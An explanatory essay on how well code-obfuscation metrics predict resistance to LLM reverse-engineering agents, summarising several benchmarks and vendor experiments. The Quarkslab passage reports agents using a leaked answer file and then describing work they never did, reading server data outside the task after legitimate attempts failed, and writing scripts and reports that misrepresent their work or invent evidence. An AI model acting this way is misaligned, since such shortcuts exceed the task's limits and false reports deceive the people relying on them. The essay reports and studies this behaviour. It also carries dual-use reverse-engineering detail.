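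As the levels rose, lexical scores fell quickly and then levelled off, while semantic scores declined more slowly. ChatDEOB had the best semantic score at level 1 (78.24%) but dropped to 58.30% at level 6, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89%. The researchers conclude that LLMs reconstruct what a program does rather than restore its original text.

DeepSeek-R1's semantic score of 62.89% measures similarity to the original code, not the share of programs it recovered. Obfuscated code scores between 61% and 86% before any model rewrites it, depending on the transformation. Averaged over the six single transformations, the obfuscated code scored 71.65% and DeepSeek-R1's rewrites scored 69.72%. By this measure, the rewrites were slightly further from the original than the obfuscated code was.

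The benchmark also reports Halstead effort, which estimates the mental work of reading code from the number and variety of its operators and operands. The clean code has an effort of 77,500. Applying the 1997 formula to the published figures gives the potencies in this table. They are approximate because the benchmark uses one clean-code figure for all transformations.

| Transformation | Potency | Similarity of untouched code | Similarity after DeepSeek-R1's rewrite | Potency left after the rewrite |
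|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque predicates | 5.74 | 70.0% | 63.1% | 0.67 |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | 5.43 | 73.7% | 74.7% | 0.32 |
| Bogus control flow | 1.53 | 71.0% | 69.4% | −0.07 |
| Control-flow flattening | 1.06 | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.13 |
| Instruction substitution | 0.23 | 86.2% | 81.6% | −0.10 |
| Immediate move | −0.06 | 60.8% | 57.4% | −0.33 |

Similarity after the rewrite does not increase from the top of the table to the bottom, as it would if potency predicted difficulty. Opaque predicates and mixed Boolean-arithmetic have almost the same potency, but their similarity scores differ by more than 11 points. Immediate moves have slightly negative potency and the lowest similarity. The rank correlation between potency and low similarity is −0.03. Six transformations and one model are too few to rule out a relationship, but these figures provide no evidence that potency predicts difficulty.

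The last column shows that most of the added complexity was easy to remove. Mixed Boolean-arithmetic raised Halstead effort more than sixfold, and DeepSeek-R1 brought it back to within a third of the clean code's figure. A negative number means the rewrite was simpler than the original, but this can happen because the model deleted something important. The researchers observed this "destructive rewriting" in general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

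The results for layered transformations better support potency as a predictor of difficulty. After DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the level 6 programs, their Halstead effort was still 369,200, almost five times that of the clean code. The average after a single transformation was 85,600. Adding layers thus makes code harder for LLMs, as it does for the students, even though the potency score is a poor way to compare different kinds of layers.

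### When the answer has to be exact

A recovered program can get a high similarity score despite an error that ruins it. In *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025) looked for exact recovery instead. They obfuscated a C function that applies one of four formulas to its input, depending on the input's remainder after division by 4. They gave the disassembled code to eight commercial LLMs and graded how much help each needed, from 0 (none) to 5 (so wrong that it would have to start again).

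They then sorted the transformations into three tiers of resistance.

- **Low:** control-flow flattening. GPT-4.5, o1 and Grok 3 needed no help, and most of the others needed only hints.
- **Moderate:** bogus control flow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed no help, but several models required an expert to rework their answers.
- **High:** instruction substitution, and all three techniques combined. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed substitution with limited guidance, but no model solved the combination.

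The paper's abstract swaps flattening and bogus control flow, but the detailed results support the order given here.

This order contradicts the ranking by cyclomatic complexity, which counts conditions. The original function has three conditions, so it scores 4. Instruction substitution adds none, so its potency by this measure is zero, yet it was the hardest single technique. Flattening adds the conditions of a dispatcher and was the easiest. This comparison follows from the definitions, since Tkachenko and colleagues did not calculate potency.

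The ranking also seems to conflict with BinDeObfBench, where substituted code received the highest similarity scores, probably because the two studies measure different things. Substitution leaves most of a program intact, so a rewrite can look very similar to the original and still contain a wrong formula. GPT-4.5, for example, kept the core operations of the test function but added constants that were not in the program. That error makes the calculation unsafe to reuse, though it might not matter to someone who only wants to understand the general design.

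The three tiers are a weak guide to current models. They are based on one short function, subjective grades and models available in March 2025, several generations ago. The researchers work for Promon, a company that sells software protection. They took the failures on combined techniques as an upper bound on what LLMs could do, but that bound applied only to models of that time reading a listing without tools.

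Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, tested correctness more strictly by running the translated code. Seven LLMs translated short functions from C++, Go, Java or JavaScript into Python, and were scored on Pass@1, the share of problems for which the first answer passes all the tests. GPT-4.1 scored 92.9% on plain code and 90.0% on obfuscated code. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 88.3% to 90.5%, although the paper's text describes this as a drop. Weaker models' scores changed more. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%.

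When GPT-4.1 deobfuscated each function before translating it, its score fell to 86.8%, and five of the other six models also did worse with this extra step. The added errors included wrong loop limits in code that otherwise looked fine. The models did not need readable code for this task, so high potency may not prevent an LLM from reusing a developer's code.

Of the five protections Wen and colleagues used, two replaced names, one stripped comments and whitespace, one inserted branches that never run, and one, CodeCipher, altered the text in ways learned specifically to hinder LLMs. Only the fake branches clearly add conditions. On Java, the average pass rate across all seven models was highest with the fake branches, at 59.9%. It was 56.6% to 58.2% with the changes to names and formatting, and 53.7% with CodeCipher. These differences are small, and plain Java averaged only 54.1%, so they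 do not establish a reliable ranking, but they do show that extra branches were not a special obstacle.

The high scores probably overstate what the same models could do with a protected product. The functions were short, the models received source code, and the protections did not include flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic or virtualization. The exercises came from versions of HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and the input could include the exercise's instructions. A model might therefore recognise the exercise and solve it using little of the protected code.

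### People and models compared

In the matched study by Doria and colleagues, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood two programs about as well as the best human analysts. One has a custom communication protocol with compression and encryption, and the other manages encrypted files. Doria and colleagues describe no obfuscating transformation in either program, so we can't tell from this result whether obfuscation slows LLMs more or less than people.

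The study does show, however, how much difficulty can vary for the same program. When Doria and colleagues replaced the tools that fetch code piece by piece with a complete decompiled version of the program, the score of Gemma 4, a fairly small model, rose from 3.2 to 6.8 out of 7 on the first program. It scored 7.0 with the output of a different decompiler. The nine models as a group showed no significant gain from a full disassembly, which lists machine instructions instead of reconstructed code.

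A complexity score computed from the developer's source code would have been identical in all these runs. The three strongest models also scored about the same whether the tools returned decompiled code or the original source. The value of making decompiled code less readable therefore depends on the model and its tools as well as on the program.

The failed runs support the same conclusion. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful tool calls and then wrote a report full of invented claims. The code's complexity did not cause these failures, since the model had barely read any of the code.

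People and LLMs moved through the code very differently. On the first program, a median of 82% of the strong models' moves between functions were jumps to an unrelated part of the program, compared with 7% for the best human analysts. Only 8% of the functions the models opened were ones they had already seen, compared with 86% for the humans. Both groups looked at about the same share of the program. Scores for nesting and data flow presumably matter for people because a reader has to remember distant details or go back for them. A model with the relevant code in its context window has less need to go back, though Doria and colleagues did not test this explanation.

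*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a clear human advantage on a more specialised task. The researchers wrote programs that encrypt an input and compare the output with a stored result. They combined 48 ciphers, three ways of handling the key and three difficulty levels to make 432 challenges. A model earned up to 25 points each for identifying the cipher, extracting the key, reproducing the encryption in Python and finding the input that the program accepts. GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, averaged 64.03 out of 100, counting the best of three attempts. A team of three human experts averaged 92.19.

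The two results are not directly comparable, because the experts analysed only the 48 programs at the hardest level, while GPT-5.4's average covers all 432. The models did worse as difficulty increased, so the gap on the same programs is probably larger. On the other hand, the experts had two hours per challenge and could look up anything online, while the models were limited to 30 rounds of interaction.

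The difficulty levels provide another test of complexity scores. At the middle level, the compiler optimises the program for speed, with no obfuscation. The models still scored lower, partly because keys became harder to trace. The hardest level also disguises the constants that distinguish one cipher from another, and the program restores them when it runs. The restoring code is simple, so this probably changes most complexity scores very little, but the models became much worse at naming the cipher. A conventional tool that searches for known constants was also affected, identifying 20 of the 48 ciphers before the change and one after it.

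As in the matched study, the model's success depended on the agent software it ran in. On the hardest combination of program and key handling, GPT-5.4 found the accepted input in 27.1% of cases with the researchers' own agent software and 39.6% with Codex, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. A difficulty rating for LLMs would therefore have to specify the agent as well as the program.

### Length, unfamiliarity and reasoning

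Of the old complexity measures, length applies most directly to LLMs, but mainly as a threshold. DeepSeek-R1 had a semantic score of 68.8% on BinDeObfBench functions over 200 lines, close to its average of 69.7%. In the matched study, the strongest models used less than 6% of their context windows. Within these limits, longer code was not much harder.

The situation changes when a program no longer fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that Windows applications exceeded a million-token window most often and Linux system programs least often. Disassembled code takes up about twice as much of the window as decompiled code. Chen and colleagues left professional obfuscators out of CREBench partly because the code they add would often make programs too long for current models.

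Potency measures relative growth, so it doesn't show whether a program has outgrown a model's context window. An obfuscator that triples a program from 10,000 tokens to 30,000 has the same length-based potency as one that triples another from 400,000 to 1.2 million, but only the second program exceeds a million-token window. Even then, an agent that can't read the whole program at once can still analyze it by fetching the parts it needs.

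Unfamiliarity explains several results that complexity scores do not. On immediate moves, the output of all nine models in the main BinDeObfBench comparison scored slightly below the untouched obfuscated code. ChatDEOB raised the score from 60.8% to 85.0%. ChatDEOB faced equally complex code, but it had trained on pairs of obfuscated and clean code that included this kind of obfuscation. A transformation that is hard for one generation of models may therefore become easy for later ones once examples enter the training data.

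In CREBench, models that could not identify a cipher tended to name a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES, the most common modern cipher, 306 times, often for lesser-known ciphers with a similar structure. Human experts also found the cipher harder to identify than the key, partly because little public information exists about some of the algorithms. If the same holds for inference code, an LLM should easily recognise standard operations such as matrix multiplication, even in complicated code, but have more trouble recognising a developer's unusual pre-processing. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used a machine-learning model as the test program.

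Identifier names matter less than the human experiments suggest. DeepSeek-R1's semantic score was 70.1% when the compiled programs kept their names and 69.7% when they did not. Renaming has a potency score of zero, which roughly fits this model's results but not those of the students in Ceccato's experiments. BinDeObfBench did not test misleading names, which may have a different effect from missing ones.

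The number of reasoning steps also seems to affect difficulty, although none of these studies counted steps directly. DeepSeek-R1 was weaker than ChatDEOB on single transformations but stronger when all six were present, which suggests that recognising a pattern is enough for one layer but not for several. In CREBench, even weaker models often identified the cipher or found the key, but far fewer reproduced the encryption and recovered the input, tasks that each depend on getting several earlier details right.

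A condition count does not distinguish easy opaque predicates from hard ones. In tests by Tkachenko and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 recognised that the product of two consecutive integers is always even, which made the fake branches irrelevant. Although the complexity score was the same for all three models, GPT-4o treated the condition as uncertain and produced the wrong program.

The experiments do not yet show how the newest models handle each transformation. The most recent models in these studies, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, were tested on programs without obfuscation. GPT-5.4 was tested on disguised constants but not on flattening or mixed Boolean-arithmetic. The detailed scores for those two techniques come from models no newer than mid-2025, most of which read a fixed piece of code and could not run it.

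## Does resilience hold when the analyst can write its own tools?

LLM analysts affect each part of the 1997 resilience rating differently. An agent can write its own deobfuscator, but the tool takes as long to run as it would for anyone else. For transformations rated one-way, a model can often supply a good substitute for the deleted information. The ratings don't cover attackers who reach the secret without deobfuscating the program.

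### Building the deobfuscator

In 1997, building a deobfuscator took a specialist programmer. The tool had to recognise a transformation in every variation the obfuscator could produce and reverse it without breaking the program. This was a lot of work for one attacker with one target, unless someone had already published a tool.

Even published tools have gaps that only more programming can fill. In *JsDeObsBench*, Chen, Jin and Lin (2025) compared two popular hand-written deobfuscators for JavaScript with six LLMs. They made 36,260 obfuscated programs by applying seven transformations, singly and in combination, to 1,298 solutions to programming exercises. They checked whether each deobfuscated program still passed the exercise's tests and measured how much shorter it was, counting operators and operands. The table gives averages over the seven single transformations.

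| Deobfuscator | Programs that still worked | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 38.3% |
| Codestral | 84.2% | 36.0% |
| JS-deobfuscator (hand-written) | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| Synchrony (hand-written) | 83.5% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64.3% | 26.7% |
| CodeLlama | 60.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.7% | 19.7% |
| Mixtral | 30.0% | 24.5% |

The hand-written tools lost most of their points on a single transformation. "Self-defending" code resists attempts to reformat it or rename its variables, and only 2 of the 1,298 self-defending programs still worked after the tools had processed them. Nearly all the programs obfuscated with the other six transformations still worked. A programmer would have to extend the tools to handle self-defending code, and the 1997 definition of resilience includes that effort.

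The first column favors tools that make few changes, because an unchanged program passes all its tests. JS-deobfuscator scored 84% while removing almost nothing. The LLMs simplified more code and also broke more of it.

Every method did worse when transformations were combined. With six at once, 20.4% of GPT-4o's programs still worked, compared with an average of 2% for the other LLMs. Chen and colleagues describe six as a threshold for both LLMs and hand-written tools. A simpler explanation for the hand-written tools is that six of the seven possible sets of six include self-defending code, which these tools could not handle even on its own. The LLMs had to fit each answer into 2,048 tokens, and some failed because they reached that limit.

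All six LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and they rewrote each program directly, without tools. An agent can instead write a script to do the rewriting, run it, see where it fails and correct it. According to the abstract of the Recon talk *Deobfuscation in the Age of Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026), agents now query disassemblers, write analysis scripts, patch programs and repeat the analysis on the result. The speakers, Nicolò Altamura and Tim Blazytko, who both work in software protection, think the important advance is that models can coordinate the whole job, not that they suddenly understand obfuscated code perfectly.

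A script for one program is much easier to write than a general-purpose deobfuscator. It can rely on quirks of that program, needs no documentation, and doesn't have to work on any other program. Agents may also narrow the gap between local and inter-procedural transformations built into the 1997 matrix, since Altamura and Blazytko expect them to apply what they learn about one function to the functions that call it. They argue this in their abstract but give no measurements there.

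The speakers name diversification as one defence that may last. The developer gives each customer a differently obfuscated copy, so a tool built for one copy fails on the next. This works best against attackers who need to reuse their tools. An agent that writes a new tool for every program is hindered less, although it has to repeat the analysis for each copy.

### Running the deobfuscator

Suppose a licence check accepts a single 40-bit number, and the only way to find it is to try every possibility. A program that tries a billion numbers a second needs at most about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the time, and at 64 bits the search could take 585 years. An LLM may write the search program faster than a person would, but the search takes just as long.

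Symbolic execution, which hands a program's conditions to a solver, is the best-studied example in deobfuscation. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (Mohseni, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Banescu's research group. A solver needed about 7.5 seconds for a problem before protection and about 438 seconds after virtualization and control-flow flattening, roughly 58 times as long. An agent that gave the same problem to the same solver would wait just as long. Still, that is only about seven minutes, and one pair of timings cannot show whether the effort grows exponentially with program size.

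More detailed measurements suggest that common transformations often fall short of that. In *Code Obfuscation Against Symbolic Execution Attacks* (2016), Banescu, Collberg and colleagues applied 39 configurations of two obfuscators to 48 small programs and timed an attack that had to explore all the reachable code. Flattening raised the number of solver queries about a hundredfold and made each query about ten times larger. Encoding the arithmetic made queries about 20 times larger. But none of the configurations added paths that depended on the program's input, so the attack had no more genuine paths to explore than before. The solver ruled out the fake branches behind opaque predicates. The group then designed transformations that do add input-dependent paths, and reported that these could make symbolic execution ineffective in practice.

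The slowdown was much smaller when the attacker needed only one particular path. A second experiment used two symbolic execution tools, KLEE and angr, on over 5,000 generated programs to search for an input that would pass a simple licence check. The table shows the average time relative to the unprotected version.

| Transformation | KLEE | angr |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded constants | 0.99 | 2.22 |
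| Opaque predicates | 1.03 | 2.25 |
| Encoded arithmetic | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| Control-flow flattening | 1.22 | 4.45 |
| Virtualization | 2.08 | 8.85 |

These averages leave out attacks that took more than an hour, so they understate the effect on the hardest programs. Even so, the same virtualization doubled the attack time for a KLEE user and multiplied it almost ninefold for an angr user. An agent that can try both tools faces the smaller delay, plus the time it spends trying the other tool.

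In a follow-up paper, *Predicting the Resilience of Obfuscated Code Against Symbolic Execution Attacks*, Banescu, Collberg and Pretschner (2017) found that the structure of the conditions sent to the solver was far more relevant to predicting attack time than cyclomatic complexity. Their best model estimated attack time with over 90% accuracy for 80% of the programs. Deobfuscator effort can therefore be quite predictable for a given attack, but the prediction does not apply to an attacker who uses a different method.

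LLM analysts often have methods other than running a solver. Mohseni and colleagues gave five LLMs code protected by flattening, opaque predicates or both, and asked them to recover the original without one. GPT-5 did best. Compared with a plain request, leading it through the reasoning step by step improved its reconstruction of the control flow by about 16% on average, and its preservation of the program's behaviour by about 20.5%. A model that recognises why a predicate is always true can discard the fake branch without a search. It can also be wrong, and one reconstruction by DeepSeek-V2 in the study contains invented structure.

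Program synthesis is another way to avoid the search. It looks for a simple piece of code that behaves like the obfuscated one. According to the abstract of Recon's *Black-box deobfuscation* (2026), the complexity of the obfuscated text does not affect this method, so it still works where symbolic reasoning fails. However, it applies to short snippets and cannot reconstruct a whole program in one step.

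An exponential search protects a secret only if the attacker cannot avoid the search, which is hard to ensure when the program has to compute or decrypt the secret.

### Recovering what the obfuscator deleted

The one-way rating for scrambled names is still correct in the strict sense. Suppose two developers write the same function, but one names a variable "speed" and the other names it "velocity". Once an obfuscator replaces both names with "a7", the two programs are identical, and no tool can determine which name was there. But as De Sutter noted, a model can still propose a useful name. It can use clues from how the remaining code uses the variable.

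Earlier systems for recovering variable names chose from a fixed vocabulary learned in training, which made unusual names hard to predict. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) presents GenNm, a language model that builds names from smaller parts, so it can produce names it rarely or never saw in training. GenNm also uses context from other functions, whereas a typical earlier system predicted names from one function at a time.

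General-purpose LLMs can give obfuscated code meaningful names without special training. In one JsDeObsBench example, an obfuscator had put meaningless names in a function that adds up the digits of a number. Codestral replaced them with meaningful names, some of which Chen and colleagues considered better than the originals. Synchrony, a hand-written deobfuscation tool, left the meaningless names in place.

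Better names can still lower a similarity score. Chen and colleagues scored each result's similarity to the original program from 0 to 1, based on wording, structure and data flow. GPT-4o's median was 0.66 across all transformations, but its score was 0.53 on renamed code. Someone who wants to prove that a rival copied their source code may need the original names, but the lower score may not matter to a rival who only wants to understand the code, since that doesn't require the original names.

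Deleting names hinders some models much more than others. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested this with SRE-Bench, a set of large programs compiled with and without symbols, the names that a compiler can leave in a finished program. Removing the symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by 10% to 15%. GPT-6-Astra scored almost the same either way (5.39 and 5.36 out of 6).

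Although DeepSeek-R1 is an older model, names made much less difference to it in BinDeObfBench. Program size may explain this. BinDeObfBench used short exercises, whereas the SRE-Bench programs average about 16,900 lines. In programs that long, names also help an analyst decide where to look.

An LLM can replace deleted comments with new ones that describe what the code does, but the code may not show why the developer chose one method over another or what else they tried. Deleting comments may still give some protection to a company whose secret is the reasoning behind an unusual design. None of the experiments here measured this.

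Cryptographic one-way functions remain resilient when the analyst can write its own tools. The output of a good hash function (which turns any input into a fixed-length value) contains no pattern that a model could use to reconstruct a random key. But Banescu and colleagues noted in 2016 that hash functions work best against attackers who only observe a program, and that attackers who can modify the program can easily disable them. If a program stores the hash of a valid licence key, an attacker cannot compute the key from the hash but may be able to remove the code that checks the key.

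An LLM could plausibly relabel a deployed model's layers or describe its architecture after an obfuscator had removed the names. It could not recover missing weights by guessing plausible values, because different weights would make a different model. Both points are inferences from how these techniques work on ordinary programs.

### Going around the protection

Deobfuscation is often unnecessary. Salim (2026) describes an experiment at Quarkslab, a company that sells software protection, in which agents had to find text strings hidden in protected programs. Early in 2026, a customer had told Quarkslab that LLMs had defeated obfuscation, citing a case in which a model recovered the strings from one of the customer's own protected libraries.

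The analyst was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran without a human approving its steps. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5. The agent had debuggers, emulators and the usual reverse-engineering libraries. Quarkslab compiled the programs for a different type of processor than the agent's computer had, so the agent could not run them directly and read the output.

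The two main targets were a tiny program with three strings and a program with six encrypted strings. In the second, each string had its own key, derived from a master key inside the program, and the program printed a string only if the user supplied its identifier. Quarkslab built both targets in several versions, from unprotected to fully protected. It gave the agent 80 minutes because recovering strings from protected code had been taking about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab counted the protection as successful if the agent ran out of time, decided that the task was impossible, or stopped at a wrong answer.

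The agent responded to flattening, mixed Boolean-arithmetic and opaque predicates in nearly the same way. It found the encrypted data and the routine that decoded it, copied that routine into its own script and ran it. If the routine was too tangled to copy, the agent emulated the program instead. Salim reports that the agents went around every protection and that Quarkslab never saw an agent defeat one.

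One of Salim's own examples suggests a small exception. An agent tested whether an expression disguised with mixed Boolean-arithmetic depended on a certain variable, and found that it did not. It had seen through one piece of obfuscation, though it left the rest of the program alone.

Some agents also bypassed the task. In one session, Quarkslab had accidentally left a file containing the answers in the agent's workspace. The agent used it, then described in detail a decryption it had never carried out. In a separate experiment, an agent had to make an Android app's login request work against a server. After its legitimate attempts failed, it noticed that the server was running on the same computer and read the data it needed from there.

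The written reports were unreliable in other ways. Quarkslab's runtime checks, which look for debuggers and emulators, led agents to describe harmless test programs as spyware or remote-control malware, sometimes with invented evidence. One agent mistook "sh2" in a file name, which stood for "string hider, version 2", for a processor family from the 1990s and spent time looking for a matching decoder.

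Salim sorts the agents' scripts into three groups. Scripts in the first group contained real, reproducible work. In the second, the agent had done real work but the script misrepresented it. For example, one script claimed to emulate the program but only printed the answer. In the third, the agent had done no real work and supplied a string, sometimes one left over from a similar challenge. The reports sounded equally confident in all three groups.

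Quarkslab concludes that LLMs have not broken obfuscation, because the agents never deobfuscated anything and the protections pushed them toward slower methods and false conclusions. Quarkslab sells protection, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and the experiment supports only part of it. The task never required deobfuscation, so the experiment does not show that the agents would have failed at it. Salim also gives no success rates for individual protections and calls the work exploratory. A protection can keep its full resilience by the 1997 definition even when the attacker extracts the secret, as happened with some of these programs.

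### Tasks that require understanding

SRE-Bench goes beyond strings and tests whether agents can understand a large protected program well enough to build something that works with it. Reverse-engineering experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, so that none could have been in a model's training data. The programs are network protocols, games, file compressors, simulated malware and device firmware. For a compressor, for example, the agent receives only the program that packs files and must write one that unpacks six archives exactly. Every program has six tasks, and an automatic grader gives one point for each.

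The experts also built 44 anti-analysis mechanisms, including encrypted code, debugger detection and virtualization of the code that starts the program. To the researchers' knowledge, more than half have no public implementation, so agents could not rely on a published tool made for those mechanisms. Each of the sixteen programs comes in eight unprotected and eight protected versions, and the firmware adds six more, for a total of 262 binaries (compiled programs) and 1,572 tasks.

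In the public test, eight models used the same simple agent software and standard analysis tools, with limits of 500 steps and six hours per binary. The scores cover only runs that the grader could mark, so they exclude refusals on safety grounds and runs that exceeded the context window.

| Model | Binaries graded | Mean score (of 6) | Fully solved | Mean score on protected binaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
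| GPT-6-Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 82.3% | 5.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 31.5% | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 26.9% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 12.5% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 3.8% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 0.8% | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0% | 0.00 |

How well the protections worked depended heavily on the model. On binaries compiled with the same options, which give the fairest comparison, protection cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6-Astra lost only 0.10 points, though it spent about one and a half times as much per point.

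Any resilience rating based on the August 2026 *SRE-Bench* results would have been out of date within weeks. That month, Columbia DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* summary gave a best score of 61.4% and described the task as far from solved. The leaderboard on Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) page, updated on 1 September, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first among five models, and the page stated that protections roughly halved success rates. The revised paper then added GPT-6-Astra, which scored 92.4%.

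GPT-6-Astra's public score calls for some caution because the model refused so often that the grader could not mark any of its runs on games or firmware. Games were its hardest category in separate tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic ran on five of their models with safeguards off and no budget limit. Both companies have staff among the paper's authors. The protections made little difference to GPT-6-Astra in these tests either, even with games included. It fully solved 88.7% of attempts on unprotected binaries and between 82.8% and 90.6% on each of the eight protected versions.

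Claude Mythos 5.1, tested only without limits, fully succeeded in 53.9% of attempts on unprotected binaries and 50.0% to 53.1% on protected ones, a far smaller drop than Fable 5.1's in the public test. The two Anthropic models had different agent software, budgets and safeguards, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but it suggests that a resilience rating should specify the attacker's resources along with the model.

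Some of the eight protected versions decrypt the whole program at the start, and others decrypt each page of code only when the program needs it. Between otherwise similar versions, page-by-page decryption lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 1.1 points when the key was in the program and by about 0.6 when a server supplied it. Stricter checks for an observer throughout the run lowered the score by only about 0.1, a difference too small to trust with 14 to 16 graded runs per version.

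After its own experiment, Quarkslab had recommended similar checks, in which a program mixes signs that it is being observed into its decryption key, so that an attacker gets a plausible wrong result instead of an error. Every protected SRE-Bench version does this, and GPT-6-Astra scored at least 5.25 on all of them. Spence and colleagues don't claim that their protections are unbreakable. Like Collberg and colleagues, they aim only to make analysis take a lot of effort.

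An agent could score highly without removing the protections, because the grader checks whether its decoder or client program works. For example, it could capture the decrypted code from memory. Spence and colleagues had seen attackers move a program's decryption routine into their own process and call it there, and added defences against this. Even after bypassing the protections, the agent still had to understand thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, and in the network programs this included decoding instructions for a small custom virtual machine.

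Much of the difficulty came from the code being unfamiliar. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both fully solved every unprotected version of a well-known compressor in which the researchers had changed about 200 lines, in around ten minutes each. Of the eight versions of the private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven and GPT-5.5 solved three, and they took about an hour and a half. If the result carries over from compressors to inference code, a developer who ships a lightly modified public runtime with a model may gain little from the modifications.

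Even the strongest agents could not always tell when they had succeeded. With four attempts per binary, GPT-6-Astra fully solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once, but only 88.0% of its individual attempts were fully correct. For 69 binaries it produced both correct and incorrect solutions, and only the private grader could distinguish them. Quarkslab's agents also often stopped at an answer that only looked right. This weakness gives some protection to secrets that are hard to verify. A stolen model is probably easier to check, because the thief can run it on the same inputs as the original app and compare the outputs. Neither experiment tested this, because none of the programs contained a machine-learning model.

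## Whose cost should be counted?

The 1997 measures include the protected program's overhead but not the monetary cost of the analyst's work. Yet obfuscation had an economic purpose from the start: Collberg and colleagues wanted to make reverse engineering impossible for a rival developer, or "at the very least economically inviable". The rival hopes to save development time and money, so the protection works if the attack costs more than it saves. Judging that requires an estimate of what the analyst spends.

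### When the attack cost was wages

Developers could manage without such an estimate while skilled labour made up most of the cost of an attack. Few people could take a protected program apart, and each could work on only one at a time. A protection that added a month to the job was expensive at any plausible salary, so developers could use delay as a measure of cost. They still had to measure how much the protection slowed the program, because their customers would notice. *The Obfuscation Executive*, a 2004 technical report by Heffner and Collberg, describes obfuscation as a trade-off between that slowdown and the resources an adversary has to spend. De Sutter describes the goal as a negative return on investment for the attacker, but gives computing time, memory and bandwidth, not money, as examples of resources that an evaluation might measure.

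With an LLM analyst, each attempt instead has a price in dollars, because providers charge by the token, the word fragment in which models read and write. Slashdot quotes a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave GPT-5.5 a difficult task that involved building a disassembler for a program written in Rust. The model finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, without human help, for $1.73.

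With metered agents, an attacker can also save time without spending much more. Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* concludes that obfuscation still multiplies the attacker's cost, but that AI changes the throughput because agents can work in parallel and overnight. A company that wants to finish ten programs sooner can now start ten agents instead of finding more experts, and the total bill is about the same as if one agent worked through the programs in turn. Obfuscation that only delays the attacker therefore protects less than it did, unless each step of the analysis depends on the result of the previous one.

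The protected code runs more slowly every time a customer uses it, whereas the attacker may have to deobfuscate it only once.

### Prices for individual transformations

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports a one-week project from April 2026 that priced individual transformations. The engineers wrote a very small program that accepts one password and compiled 22 versions of it with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The program did not contain the password, so the analyst had to find it by working out a simple four-round cipher and running it backwards.

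The analyst was Claude Opus 4.6. It could use the disassembler and decompiler IDA Pro and write its own scripts, but had to solve the task by static analysis. A second instance of the same model graded each result out of six, could grant more time, and stopped runs it judged to be stuck.

Two of the virtualized versions hung, leaving 20 usable targets. Opus 4.6 solved eight of them, all with full marks. In the table, "JIT" (just-in-time) refers to transformations that keep the code in an encrypted intermediate form and produce machine instructions only when the program runs. The last column gives the attack cost after the engineers switched a transformation to its most aggressive settings, which they did for six of the solved versions.

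| Protection | Result | Attack cost | Time | Attack cost, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | $0.43 | 1 min 55 s | $0.36 (plain rerun) |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic (MBA) | Solved | $0.47 | 2 min 20 s | $0.71 |
| Flattening | Solved | $1.27 | 6 min 56 s | $1.69 |
| Encoded constants | Solved | $1.65 | 9 min 38 s | Not tested |
| Virtualization | Solved | $6.00 | 25 min 28 s | $5.07 |
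| JIT | Failed | $5.90 | 32 min 18 s | – |
| Dynamic JIT | Failed | About $6 | Stopped | – |
| Encoded constants + MBA | Solved | $1.08 | 6 min 13 s | $1.21 |
| Flattening + MBA | Solved | $1.47 | 8 min 3 s | $6.60 |
| Virtualization + MBA | Solved | $3.85 | 19 min 5 s | $5.96 |
| Flattening + virtualization | Failed | About $3 | Stopped | – |
| Dynamic JIT + MBA | Failed | About $3 | Stopped | – |
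| Virtualization + encoded constants | Failed | About $5 | Stopped | – |
| Seven heavy combinations | All failed | About $2 to $6 each | Six stopped | – |

Mixed Boolean-arithmetic added four cents to the attack cost. The same kind of transformation raised Halstead effort more than sixfold in BinDeObfBench, so here too a transformation with high potency added little difficulty.

Of the transformations that the model overcame, virtualization had the largest effect, multiplying the attack cost by 14. One layer of interpretation slows code about tenfold, according to the 1997 estimate. If that holds for this program, the developer slows the protected section about tenfold on every customer's machine to make a single attack $5.57 more expensive.

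The failures were partial. Against JIT, Opus 4.6 identified the parts that held the cipher but could not recover the constants it needed. Against two nested layers of virtualization, it recovered the outer layer but used most of its budget doing so. Elastic Security Labs thinks the model might have finished both jobs with more money and some guidance.

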